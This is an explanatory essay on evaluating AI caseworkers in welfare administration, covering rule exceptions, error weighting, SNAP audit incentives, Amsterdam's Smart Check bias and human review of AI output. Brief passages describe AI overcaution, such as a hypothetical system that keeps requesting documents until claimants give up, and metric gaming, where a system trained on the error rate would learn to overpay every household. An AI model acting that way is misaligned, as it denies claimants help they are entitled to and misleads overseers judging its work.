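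Both models were very small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), because the researchers kept the confidential records on their own computers. The researchers also tested eight other models, most of them larger, on ten pairs of households from public data. These models usually gave the same answer when given the same pair again, but switched principles between pairs. A model might favour the household more likely to become homeless again in one pair and the household more likely to stay housed in the next. When given only predictions of the risk of becoming homeless again, each model applied one principle throughout, though GPT-3.5 followed the opposite principle to the others.

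This helps explain how a model can be rigid when a rule is clear and erratic when there isn't one. To apply an income limit, the model compares two numbers, and the result is the same however it words its reasoning. To judge who is more vulnerable, it first has to decide what vulnerability means. Suppose one woman is healthy but sleeps in her car, and another has a shelter bed and a failing kidney. The choice between them depends on whether housing or health takes priority. If the instructions don't specify this, the model's choice can depend on chance variation in its output or a minor detail elsewhere in the file. An agency can make the model more consistent by giving it a scoring formula, but the model may then be too rigid with people the formula fits badly.

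Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, found a similar need for judgement in a task that sounds clerical. A Canadian child-welfare agency writes a plan for each family it works with. Llama 3.1, another small model, read about 6,000 case notes and marked whether each showed work on an activity in the plan, but made no decisions about the families. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, its agreement with a human reader was 0.60 for the shortest cases, 0.40 for long cases and 0.47 for the longest.

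Some of the model's mistakes were simple, such as not recognising a hospital's initials. Others involved notes that people also found hard to judge. One plan called for the agency to put two separated parents in touch with a mediator, but the caseworker reluctantly ended up mediating between them. The agency's own staff could see arguments for and against counting that as work on the plan. In the longest cases, the family's circumstances had often changed so much that the plan was out of date. A parent under house arrest, for example, could no longer leave home to see their child. Checking notes against that plan would waste time, because the family needed a new one.

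### Is strictness a fault?

The best argument for refusing the family on $151 is that approving them may be illegal. If the law sets the limit and lets nobody waive it, giving them same-day food stamps is a wrongful award. The people who said yes were imagining themselves as counsellors. Nobody had told them whether a counsellor may waive the limit, and they would never have to explain the payment to an auditor. DiSorbo and colleagues acknowledge that professionals might follow the rules more closely, and that strictness may be preferable where an exception has serious legal consequences or affects many other people.

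The ten cases also mix very different kinds of rules. A professor can extend an essay deadline they set, and a shopper can call the friend who set the price limit for the flour. But a loan officer may have no power to change the bank's credit policy, and a welfare counsellor certainly can't amend a statute. Bending the rule could be common sense in the first two cases and misconduct in the others, so it would be a mistake to prefer flexible models in general.

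Applying the limit strictly also protects people who don't get the exception. Another family on $151 might meet a less generous counsellor, or read about the limit and not apply. And if $151 is close enough to approve, $152 is only a dollar more. A counsellor who approves everyone up to $176 has created a new limit that no legislature chose, and a family on $177 can make the same complaint.

But the rule's purpose is a reason to help the family today. A limit on same-day help is presumably meant to identify families who can't wait, and one extra dollar a month doesn't help a family wait 45 days. Wrongly refusing is also worse than wrongly paying. If the family would get food stamps eventually, paying today mainly changes the date, while refusing could mean weeks without enough to eat. The problem of $152 shows that the limit has to be somewhere, but a caseworker could still ask families just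 above it whether they have any food.

In the war-crimes experiment, GPT-4o decided like a law student, and Posner and Saran argue that few people think students make better judges than judges do. But the students may have been better at the exercise, since three of the 31 judges wrote reasons that contradicted their own decisions. Posner and Saran make a broader and stronger point that judges who soften a harsh rule can prevent absurd results and help keep the public's confidence in the law. However, Lipsky found that the same freedom lets officials favour people they like.

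Knowing who has the power to make an exception resolves much of this disagreement. If the caseworker has it, refusing without considering the family's hardship is a mistake like the one in the Australian software, which treated "may" as "must". If a supervisor has it, the caseworker should refer the case. If nobody has it, the caseworker should refuse, explain why, mention any other help available, and tell whoever is responsible for the rule how it is affecting people. The remaining disagreement is about when someone who may make an exception should do so, which is harder to settle.

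### The departure curve

An evaluator can test this by changing one fact in a file step by step, running each version many times, and plotting a departure curve, which shows how often the system departs from the rule at each step. Refusals and referrals need separate curves, because a system that doesn't depart from the rule may be doing either. The evaluator also needs to count runs that produce no decision, since agents with loose instructions sometimes read a file and stop.

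Suppose the income limit for food stamps is $150, but a supervisor may waive it for families with no food and an income of up to $200. The evaluator writes a file for such a family, changes only the income, and runs each version 20 times on three systems. Each entry in this invented example shows how often the system paid, refused and referred.

| Monthly income | System A | System B | System C |
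|---|---|---|---|
| $149 | 20 / 0 / 0 | 20 / 0 / 0 | 20 / 0 / 0 |
| $151 | 0 / 20 / 0 | 16 / 4 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 20 |
| $176 | 0 / 20 / 0 | 10 / 10 / 0 | 0 / 1 / 19 |
| $226 | 0 / 20 / 0 | 4 / 16 / 0 | 0 / 20 / 0 |

System A never pays anyone wrongly, but it also never alerts the supervisor to families who could have had a waiver. System B's decisions are the closest to the public's, but it has no authority to make any of its 30 departures from the rules. System C is right in all but one run.

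The same figures show how much depends on luck. The chance that two identical families get different outcomes is:

1 − (share paid² + share refused² + share referred²)

At $176, two identical families would get different outcomes half the time under System B (1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5) and about 10% of the time under System C (1 − (0.05² + 0.95²) ≈ 0.1). Twenty runs are enough to detect inconsistency as large as System B's but can miss rare departures. A system that departs in one run out of ten has about a 12% chance of showing no departures in 20 runs.

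The evaluator can then keep the family on $151 and change only the sentence about who may waive the limit. A good system would refer the case if a supervisor can waive the limit, refuse if nobody can, and decide for itself if it has that power. The test has to accept a referral as an answer. In the St. Louis study, GPT-4 at first declined to choose between homeless households on the grounds that it was not qualified, and Pokharel and colleagues repeated the request until it chose. They needed a choice for their comparison, but an agency testing a caseworker might have preferred the first response. The test should also count referrals of families on $149 or $226 as mistakes, so that a system can't pass by referring everyone.

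If the system may grant waivers, the evaluator needs to know which ones are justified. A panel of experienced officials, like the one suggested for Denise's file, could settle this if its members have the power to grant such waivers in real life, but a public vote won't. The officials might all approve a family on $151, all refuse one on $400, and split over $176. Where they split, the system may decide either way, as long as it treats identical families alike and never treats a family worse for being closer to the limit. Claude models failed a similar check in one of DiSorbo and colleagues' cases, about returning a damaged shirt. The models' refusals fell and then rose again as people's refusals steadily declined.

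An evaluator can keep income at $151 and vary other facts. The system should take into account that the family has a month's food in the cupboard, but not that the mother repeats her request more forcefully. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) compared 60 models and found that newer ones hold their position more often when a user pushes. An agency should still check its own system, because otherwise the most persistent claimants may get the most exceptions.

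Evaluators should test the system on a rule by giving it the whole manual it will use at work. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) tested models that judge whether rules on AI behaviour have been broken. For 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the model, the verdict changed significantly when the rule appeared in a full set instead of alone, and the change was nearly always towards leniency. A system that applies a rule rigidly when given only that rule may therefore be more lenient when given the whole manual.

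Copying a rule out of the manual can also remove its qualifications. *BMMS* (2026) reports that this happens when software extracts rules for testing models, making models appear to break rules more often than they do. If the evaluator's copy of the food-stamp rule leaves out an "unless" clause for families with a newborn, a system that correctly pays such a family will appear to have broken the rule.

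## Which mistakes matter most, and how can a score reflect that?

An accuracy score counts a wrongful denial and a wrongful award as one mistake each. Suppose two AI caseworkers decide the same 1,000 claims, and 800 of the claimants are entitled to the benefit. Both systems get 950 claims right.

| | Granted | Denied |
|---|---|---|
| Entitled (800 people) | A: 755, B: 795 | A: 45, B: 5 |
| Not entitled (200 people) | A: 5, B: 45 | A: 195, B: 155 |

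System A turns away nine times as many entitled people as System B, but System B pays nearly a quarter of the people it should have refused. To choose between them, an agency has to decide how much worse one mistake is than the other. If a wrongful denial is five times as bad as a wrongful award, it counts as 5 points and a wrongful award as 1, so A's mistakes total 45 × 5 + 5 = 230 points and B's total 5 × 5 + 45 = 70.

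### When should a doubtful claim succeed?

The same weights can help with a single doubtful claim. Let p be the probability that the claimant is entitled. Granting the claim is a mistake only if she isn't, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C(award), where C(award) is the cost of a wrongful award. The expected cost of denying it is p × C(denial). Granting is the cheaper choice when:

(1 − p) × C(award) < p × C(denial)

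which rearranges to:

p > C(award) / (C(award) + C(denial))

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half. If a wrongful denial is five times as bad as a wrongful payment, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 5), or one sixth. Suppose Denise's caseworker estimates a 30% chance that she had good cause to quit. The expected harm is 0.7 from paying her and 1.5 from refusing her, so paying her is better under the formula, even though she probably isn't entitled.

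An agency usually can't base its threshold for accepting a fact on how serious each kind of mistake would be, because the law sets the standard of proof. If a fact has to be more likely than not, the threshold is a probability of one half. A formula that weighs the mistakes is more useful for choices the law leaves open, such as which denials a second official should check.

The formula also leaves out the option of asking for more evidence. Suppose a phone call to Denise would settle the question, and the staff time and delay count as a loss of 0.2. The call is worth making if granting and denying straight away would both have an expected loss above 0.2. That is true of denying when p is above 4% and of granting when p is below 80%, so the caseworker should ring her when p is between those two figures. The call is worth most when p is one sixth, where granting and denying have the same expected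 loss. Real phone calls settle less than this one, which narrows the range.

This works only if p is realistic. If an AI caseworker gives many claimants a 30% chance of being entitled, about three in ten of them should be. An evaluator has to check this against cases with known answers.

### Three fewer denials, twenty more awards

The second prompt that Simpson and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 prevented three wrongful denials and caused 20 wrongful awards. It is an improvement only if one wrongful denial is worse than about 6.7 wrongful awards (20 / 3). The weighted total of the model's mistakes rises from 35 to 40 if a wrongful denial counts as five wrongful awards, but falls from 70 to 60 if it counts as ten. An evaluator can publish the break-even weight and let the agency choose its own.

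The 6.7 figure depends on the mix of cases in the test. If an agency's claimants included twice as many entitled people for each unentitled person as the test does, the same prompt would prevent six wrongful denials for every 20 wrongful awards, and the break-even weight would be 3.3. Test writers deliberately choose difficult cases, so an agency has to adjust the error counts to match its own caseload before it weights them.

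### What American food-aid audits count

An agency can weigh only the mistakes it finds. An auditor can find a household that gets too much money because it stays in the records, but a person wrongly refused may give up, leaving a closed file that nobody reopens. SNAP, the American food-aid programme, audits the two groups separately and measures very different things in each.

To calculate SNAP's payment error rate, reviewers sample households that receive benefits and work out what each should have received. They add the overpayments and underpayments, then divide by the total benefits paid. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, gives the example of a state that issues $10 million. It pays $200,000 to ineligible households, overpays eligible ones by $300,000 and underpays others by $100,000. Its error rate is 6%, because the underpayments add to the total instead of cancelling part of it.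 For fiscal year 2026, reviewers ignore monthly errors of $58 or less if the household is eligible. The sample excludes households that the state turned away.

The federal agriculture department, which oversees SNAP, reported a national rate of 10.62% for fiscal 2025, or $10.1 billion in wrong payments (USDA, 2026). The rate is not an estimate of fraud, as the department said when it published the previous year's rate of 10.93% (USDA, 2025).

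The second measure, the case and procedural error rate, covers households whose benefits a state denied, ended or suspended. The rate for fiscal 2024, the latest available as of June 2026, was 43.81%. State rates ranged from 7.07% in South Dakota to 82.30% in Georgia, according to USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025).

USDA's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* gives a 2023 error rate of 44.5% for refusals, which includes unclear notices, late letters and missed procedural steps as well as wrong decisions. The decision itself was inaccurate in 17% of cases, or about one in six. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, overlook this distinction when they say that 44% of refusals were wrong, and FRAC makes a similar claim about states with rates above 50%. Procedural errors still matter, because a bad notice can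 make an eligible family miss its chance to appeal. But an evaluator should report them separately from wrong decisions, since a clearer letter won't help a family that should have been paid.

The measure also misses some people. FRAC explains that if an applicant can't get through to a caseworker for the required interview, the state records a proper denial for "failure to complete interview."

### When only one kind of mistake has a price

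Until recently the federal government paid the full cost of SNAP benefits. From October 2027, under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025, a state's share will depend on its payment error rate. States with a rate below 6% will pay nothing. The share rises to 5% of benefits at a rate of 6%, 10% at 8%, and 15% at 10% or above, though states with rates above 13.33% get a temporary exemption. Corinth (2026) calculates in *Paying for Payment Errors* that a 15% share would cost California $1.9 billion a year. Digital Government Hub's *Reducing SNAP Error Rates Initial Observations from Modeling Public QC Data* (2026) points out that states face no such charge for wrongly refusing people.

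On December 6, 2026, leaders of both parties released a draft farm bill that would delay the charge until 2030, according to the Times Republican's *Farm bill deal would delay increased state cost-share for nutrition assistance* (2026). The conservative House Freedom Caucus opposes the delay.

Corinth finds that the law rewards states for turning away some households, as critics say, but not others. Enrolling a household lowers the state's error rate if the household's expected error, as a share of its benefit, is below the state's current rate. Enrolling a pensioner on a fixed income usually lowers the rate, while enrolling an eligible driver whose pay changes every week may raise it.

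In an invented state, 1,000 households all receive the same benefit. For the 800 with steady incomes, payments are off by 3% on average. For the other 200, whose earnings vary, they are off by 25%. The error rate is 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 25% = 7.4%, so the state owes 5% of its benefit costs. If it finds reasons to refuse the 200, its rate drops to 3% and it owes nothing, even if all of them were entitled to help. An agency that judged an AI caseworker by this rate would count the refusals as an improvement.

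The formula also penalises underpayments more than overpayments of the same size. If a household should get $300, paying $400 is an error of 100/400, or 25%, while paying $200 is an error of 100/200, or 50%. Overpaying by up to $58 doesn't count as an error but increases the total paid, so it lowers the rate slightly. A system trained only to minimise the rate would learn to overpay every eligible household by $58.

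It is unclear how far states have responded by refusing eligible people. The number of households on SNAP fell by 9.9% between June 2025 and April 2026, while unemployment rose slightly. CBPP (2026), a progressive research group, says that some states have tried to reduce errors partly by making SNAP harder for eligible families to get. Corinth compared states by how much they stood to gain from a lower error rate. Caseloads fell by an average of 10.3% in the states with the most to gain and by about 7% in the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and much of it came from Arizona, which lost half its caseload. However, the comparison can't detect an effect that was the same in every state, and the law also tightened work requirements, which may explain some of the fall.

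The rate is also too imprecise to set a state's bill. *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* (Bauer and Schanzenbach, 2026) puts the typical margin of error at about 2.2 percentage points either way, while the middle bands are only two points wide. A state could introduce a better AI caseworker and still get a larger bill because of which files were sampled that year.

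### The case for strictness

Wrongful awards are expensive, and under the old arrangement the states that made them didn't have to pay for them. Boccia and Turman (2026), in *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors*, argue that Congress should not let states with high error rates keep passing the cost to federal taxpayers. AEI's *Why Congress Shouldn’t Change SNAP’s New Payment Error Approach* (2026) adds that states have begun tightening their checks now that errors cost them money, and that overpayments also hurt poor households because the agency has to try to recover the money.

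The cost formula also leaves out how the approval threshold affects who applies. If people learn that a one-in-six chance of being entitled is enough for approval, more of them will apply with weak claims, and the programme will cost more. A programme that pays many people who don't qualify may also lose the public support it depends on.

These are good reasons to put a realistic cost on wrongful awards, but they don't justify leaving wrongful denials out of the calculation, as the new charge does. Reducing one mistake also doesn't always increase the other. FRAC expects backlogs to raise the payment error rate as well as keep eligible people out, because staff who fall behind pay benefits based on outdated information. Code for America's *Common Missteps on the Road to Lower SNAP Payment Error Rates* (2026) warns state legislatures that some proposed changes to SNAP rules would probably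 increase payment errors.

### Taking money back

Households usually have to repay SNAP overpayments even when they did nothing wrong, according to CBPP (2025). State agencies were responsible for more than half of the dollars paid in error in fiscal 2022. Suppose an agency overpays a family by $80 a month for ten months. The family spends the extra money on food and then owes $800. If the agency had paid the right amount from the start, the family would have had less to spend but no debt.

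Agencies often collect overpayments by reducing later benefits, so the family may have less than it needs long after the original mistake. Taxpayers don't gain much either. AEI cites research suggesting that agencies eventually recover less than 20% of overpayments.

The cost of a wrongful award therefore depends on how long it goes unnoticed and whether the agency will ask for the money back. If recovery doubles the cost from 1 to 2, and a wrongful denial still costs 5, the threshold for granting a claim rises from one sixth to two sevenths, or about 29%. An agency that writes off overpayments caused by its own mistakes can be more generous with doubtful claims.

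The score should count demands for money that a person never owed, as in Robodebt, separately from other mistakes. Someone refused a benefit has to manage without it from that day, while someone facing a false debt has to find money they have already spent.

### Claims that never reach a decision

In *Administrative Burden* (2018), Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan divide the burden of dealing with an agency into learning, compliance and psychological costs. Learning costs come from finding out that a benefit exists and whether you qualify. Compliance costs are the forms, documents and appointments. Psychological costs include stress, stigma and the loss of control over your affairs. Denise has to find out that someone who quit can claim at all, get a letter about her father's dementia, and explain her family's troubles to a stranger. Corinth cites research by Finkelstein and Notowidigdo that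 found the obstacles to enrolling in SNAP tend to be greater for needier people.

An AI caseworker could add to these harms without making a wrong decision. Suppose it cautiously keeps asking for documents, and each request leads 10% of the remaining entitled claimants to give up. After three requests, about 27% of them (1 − 0.9³) have dropped out. If it decides the remaining claims correctly, it will still get a perfect grant-or-deny score, because it never denied the people who gave up. The evaluator can avoid this by counting everyone who started a claim.

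A test can check whether any possible answer to a question would have changed the decision, rather than reward systems just for asking less, since some requests are necessary. If Denise has already proved that her father can't be left alone, asking for a second doctor's letter only makes her wait longer.

A correct decision can also come too late. Magesh and colleagues note that the share of unemployment payments made on time fell from 90% to 52% during the pandemic. As of 2017, injured veterans waited an average of five to seven years for a disability appeal decision, and an estimated 7% died before getting one. A score that records only the final decision would not distinguish a grant made after six days from one made after six years.

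Some agencies already track speed separately. The New Mexico Health Care Authority's *FFY 2025 SNAP Performance Report* has separate goals for payment errors, for errors in denials and closures, and for processing 95% of applications on time. The goal for denials and closures is a 1% error rate. The state's actual rate a year earlier was 53.56%, so a separate goal is not enough to keep errors low.

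### One mistake repeated across thousands of claims

The cost formula adds up mistakes as though each were independent. Mistakes by human caseworkers roughly are, because people misread different rules on different days, but a single AI system applies the same misreading to everyone.

Suppose a new rule affects 10,000 people. In one agency, 100 officials each handle 100 of these people, and each official has a 2% chance of misreading the rule. In another, a single AI system handles all 10,000 and has the same 2% chance of misreading it. Both agencies will make 200 wrong decisions on average. In the first, two officials will typically misread the rule, and a colleague may notice. In the second, there is a 98% chance that nobody is harmed and a 2% chance that all 10,000 people are.

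The second agency is taking a much bigger risk. Ten thousand wrong decisions could overwhelm its appeals staff. Rerunning the same model may not help, since Claude Opus 4.6 repeated its wrongful denials every time. However, uniform decisions reduce the differences between officials that Magesh and colleagues call "benefits roulette."

A random audit can easily miss a mistake repeated across many cases. Suppose a mistake affects 5,000 of a million households, or 0.5%. A sample of 155 files, the number federal reviewers checked in Delaware for fiscal 2023, has a 46% chance of including none of those households. An evaluator will do better by listing the unusual kinds of case and testing several of each. The score should also record the largest number of people affected by any single mistake.

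### Smart Check and errors by group

Mistakes can also fall mainly on one group of people. Amsterdam tried hard to prevent this in Smart Check, a system for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Smart Check gave each application a risk score based on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and flagged those above a cut-off. It was not a language model and didn't decide claims. The city left out gender and nationality. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

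Investigators could demand bank statements and visit people's homes, so a wrong flag did harm even if the person eventually got the benefit. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by an investigative newsroom, compares four ways of measuring whether the first version of the model was fair:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
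| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was harsher on Dutch applicants by the second measure and harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the other three. The measures conflict because investigators had labelled a larger share of non-Dutch applicants' files as worth investigating, about 60% compared with about 47% for Dutch applicants, as inferred from the figures.

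A simpler example shows why no adjustment can remove the conflict. Suppose a model catches 80% of faulty applications and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones in each of two groups of 1,000 people. If the first group has 200 faulty applications, the model makes 160 correct flags and 80 wrong ones, so a third of its flags are wrong. If the second group has 400, it makes 320 correct flags and 60 wrong ones, so only 16% are wrong. A sound application is equally likely to be flagged in either group, but a flag is about twice as likely to be wrong in the first. The labels could also be biased, since they came from past investigations.

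Amsterdam chose the third measure, to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. The fourth seems closer to what an honest applicant would care about, the chance of being wrongly investigated. For an AI caseworker that decides claims, the equivalent is the share of entitled people it refuses in each group.

To correct the bias, the city changed how much weight the model gave each past case, based on whether the applicant had a Western nationality. In tests, this almost removed the gap in wrong flags between Western and non-Western applicants. But it widened the gap between full-time parents and other people, which the city hadn't tried to correct.

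The city then ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model in 2023, and the bias reversed. The model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. More than half of the training cases had been labelled worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people, so the cut-off for flagging an application was probably too low. Raising it would have reduced flags, but Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain.

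Some of the reversal could be chance. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 120 men and 146 women, a rate 22% higher for women. A gap that large in either direction would appear about 8% of the time even if the model treated men and women alike. An agency that wants to compare smaller groups, such as migrant women with children, needs far more cases.

Amsterdam stopped the Smart Check pilot in November 2023. Its public Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, was last changed in September 2025. The entry marks Smart Check as out of use but still includes the claims that the model treats groups more equally and picks cases better than staff do, both of which the pilot had contradicted.

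Amsterdam went back to having caseworkers choose whom to investigate after the pilot ended. The city's own analysis had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. Few agencies measure bias in their staff's decisions before testing an automated system. Without that comparison, Amsterdam could have wrongly concluded that ending the pilot had removed the bias.

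## Do human reviewers catch an AI caseworker's mistakes?

Agencies often promise that a person will check the software's output, but Michigan's fraud findings were often wrong even when staff had probably played some part in them. A check is only useful if the reviewer accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. An evaluator can test this by giving reviewers some of each.

### Suggestions of known quality

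In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit groups in Los Angeles. They help people apply for SNAP and many other programmes, but don't decide claims. Between May and July 2025, each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question.

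The questions came from a set of 770. To build it, the researchers used federal audit data to find the errors that state agencies made most often, had GPT-4 write questions about them, and had SNAP auditors revise the questions and confirm the answers. In one question, a client wants to deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, which is allowed only if the client is older or disabled.

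The trial used answers collected in advance from two OpenAI models instead of a live chatbot. For each question, the researchers chose the most helpful right answer and, where they had one, the most plausible wrong answer. They also set how many wrong suggestions each caseworker would see, from none to 21. The results therefore depend less on how good chatbots were in 2025 than on how people respond to advice of a given quality.

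| Share of suggestions that were right | Caseworkers' average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

The best suggestions raised caseworkers' accuracy by 27 percentage points, but a caseworker who copied them all would have scored at least 96%. Caseworkers fell furthest short of the suggestions' accuracy on hard questions, where those working alone got 22% right and those who saw only correct suggestions got just 65%.

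Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions. Caseworkers working alone got 75% of these right, and a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by about two-thirds. They also ignored good suggestions on questions they couldn't answer themselves.

### Too much trust and too little

The 35 questions for which the trial had both a right and a wrong suggestion show that both problems can have the same cause. Working alone, caseworkers got 38 of every 100 answers right and 62 wrong. A right suggestion raised the number of right answers to 73, correcting 35 of the 62 wrong answers, or 56%. A wrong suggestion lowered it to about 18.5, a loss of 19.5 of the 38 right answers, or 51%. By this rough measure, right suggestions were hardly more persuasive than wrong ones.

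Someone who follows about half of all suggestions, good or bad, will seem too trusting when the chatbot is wrong and too sceptical when it is right. Other results from the trial fit this explanation. The caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its real accuracy (0.04, where 1 would be perfect), and they agreed with bad chatbots about as often as with good ones. The median time per question was 37 seconds with suggestions and 38 without, so they don't seem to have spent extra time checking.

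Telling staff to trust the chatbot more would probably raise their scores if it was usually right, but they would also accept more of its mistakes. Gosciak and colleagues think that as chatbots improve, staff ignoring good advice will be a bigger problem than staff accepting bad advice. That is reasonable for average accuracy, but an average doesn't show which clients the mistakes harm. Gosciak and colleagues also suggest that caseworkers perhaps shouldn't use a chatbot at all for the most consequential questions, such as whether a client is eligible.

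A chatbot also has to be much more accurate to help with easy questions than with hard ones. Over the 35 questions, a right suggestion added 35 points and a wrong one took away 19.5, so a chatbot would help if it was right more than 36% of the time (19.5 / 54.5). On the easy questions, a right suggestion added only about 10 points and a wrong one took away about 50, so it would have to be right more than about 80% of the time. The 80% figure is very rough because only four of the 35 questions were easy. Still, a chatbot could easily improve staff's answers to obscure questions while making their answers to routine ones worse.

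The trial made the suggestions difficult to check. The researchers asked participants not to use Google or other tools, and the suggestions included no quotations from the rules, so participants had to judge them from memory. Participants also said only about half of the questions resembled their daily work. An official who specialises in one programme and has the manual and time to read it should do better.

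The trial was inspired by a real chatbot made by Nava, a company that builds software for public services. The researchers estimate that Nava's chatbot would have been right 76% to 82% of the time on the trial's question sets. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, a report by Chen, Esposito and colleagues published by Nava, describes a 14-week pilot of the chatbot with 61 caseworkers. About 65% of those with access used it, and use declined over time. The report also says the chatbot improved accuracy by 40%, which is apparently a relative figure, since the average gain in the trial was 21 percentage points on a base of 49%.

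### How the comparison changed the verdict in Colorado

Magesh and colleagues tested AI on an earlier part of the job, choosing what to ask. They worked with Colorado's labor department on past unemployment claims from people who, like Denise, had quit their jobs. One language model suggested topics to follow up, such as a disagreement between the worker and the employer. A second drafted questions, which an official could edit, delete or add to.

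Eight officials handled 200 claims, alternating weeks with and without the tool. Each claim went to four of them, two with the tool and two without. They produced 788 drafts. Six of the department's quality reviewers and senior managers compared drafts in pairs without knowing where each came from.

All eight officials found the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly. Half thought it saved time, but it saved an average of four seconds per claim, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It also made the drafts slightly longer, with 4.3 questions instead of 3.8.

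| Comparison | What the reviewers preferred |
|---|---|
| AI alone, or the questions originally sent | AI 54%, original 31% |
| Officials without AI, or the questions originally sent | Officials 56%, original 26% |
| Officials with AI, or officials without it | No clear difference |
| Officials with AI, or AI alone | Officials with AI |

Officials in the trial also wrote better questions than the originals without any AI, so an agency that made only the first comparison could have credited the improvement to the tool and bought it. Magesh and colleagues offer several possible reasons why officials did better even without AI. The department chose the participants, who may have been more skilled than average. They worked without the pressure of a backlog, and the trial's software put the relevant facts in one place. They may also have taken more care because they knew someone was studying their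 work.

The comparison with the original questions is still useful, since those are what claimants actually received. If an agency can't give its staff more time, a tool that does better than their everyday work might still help claimants. Magesh and colleagues expect the tool to be most useful when a surge in claims forces an agency to hire inexperienced staff, but the trial didn't test it under those conditions. The first comparison also used only 90 pairs, and a preference that strong would arise by chance about one time in ten. The agency would learn more by giving the tool to randomly chosen staff during an ordinary busy month.

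The tool may have helped the officials who needed it most. Two officials, whose drafts without it were worse than their colleagues', said that it often found topics they would have missed, and the reviewers strongly preferred the drafts these two wrote with it. This is a good reason to test such tools on new staff, but two people are far too few to establish that AI makes officials more consistent.

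The models were also small, with 8 billion parameters, because claimants' records had to stay on the department's own secure computers. A stronger model might have produced a measurable gain, but it might also have made fewer obvious mistakes, leaving the officials with subtler ones to find.

Magesh and colleagues found no evidence that officials relied on the tool too much or too little. Officials used 22% of the AI's drafts unchanged and discarded only 1%, and their edits improved the drafts on average. This is encouraging, but nobody had planted mistakes in the drafts, so the 22% could include bad drafts that officials missed. Missing a mistake is also less serious when reviewing questions than when reviewing determinations, because a poor question may waste Denise's afternoon but a wrongful denial costs her income.

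### Officials who could see the original records

Some officials have caught a machine's mistakes on the job. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate. From August 2016, software gave most calls a risk score from 1 to 20. It marked some high-risk calls for mandatory investigation, which staff could skip only with a supervisor's approval. A technical fault caused the software to miscalculate some scores, and the researchers later worked out the scores it should have shown.

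Staff chose to investigate 57% of the calls that the software had marked mandatory by mistake, compared with 66% of all calls marked mandatory. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among calls displayed with scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. More than half of the underscored calls they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others, so staff had evidently noticed something that the score missed.

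A score counts as wrong here only if it differs from what the software should have calculated. A family that the software flagged by mistake may still have needed a visit, so the 57% does not mean that staff missed more than half of the errors. The researchers also studied the fault after it happened, so they couldn't vary the conditions to find out why staff did well.

They suggest two likely reasons. Staff could still see the correct facts in the records behind the score, and they had learned to make these decisions before the software arrived. The Los Angeles caseworkers had only the question and their memory. An agency that plans to save money by training new staff only to approve drafts may, in a few years, have nobody who can tell when a draft is wrong.

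Some groups of reviewers clearly catch more of an AI's mistakes than others, though training may not be the only reason. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public used an AI to help with an identification task. On easy items where the AI was wrong, about 8% of the cadets' answers followed it, compared with 18% of the public's. An agency therefore can't assume that its own staff will respond to AI mistakes the way participants in a study did.

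The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelling data with an AI's help were less likely to correct its errors when doing so took extra work. An agency should expect more approvals if approving a draft takes one click and rejecting it takes a page of reasons. Such a barrier doesn't stop everyone, though. Allegheny's staff needed permission to overrule mandatory flags and still overruled a third of them.

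Reviewers can also agree with a machine just because it confirms what they already think. In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a mock prediction system. The officers trusted and followed advice that matched their own intuition, and explanations did not change their trust. Officers who review this way may catch a mistake that seems strange to them but miss one that fits a prejudice.

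In another pair of experiments, people judged teachers after seeing a prediction of their performance. The participants did not defer to an algorithm when other evidence contradicted it. But they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert, if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. In Los Angeles, by contrast, changing a client's age or gender had no significant effect on accuracy when that detail was irrelevant to the answer. An evaluator should put the same mistake in files from different groups to see whether reviewers catch it equally often.

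### Can a human check make things worse?

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and argued that they rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, which most people can't do. In one of Green's examples, London police judged a facial-recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Green argues that if reviewers can't catch mistakes, requiring human review gives an agency false confidence in a bad system. The official who approved a decision may then be blamed for it, even though somebody more senior chose the software.

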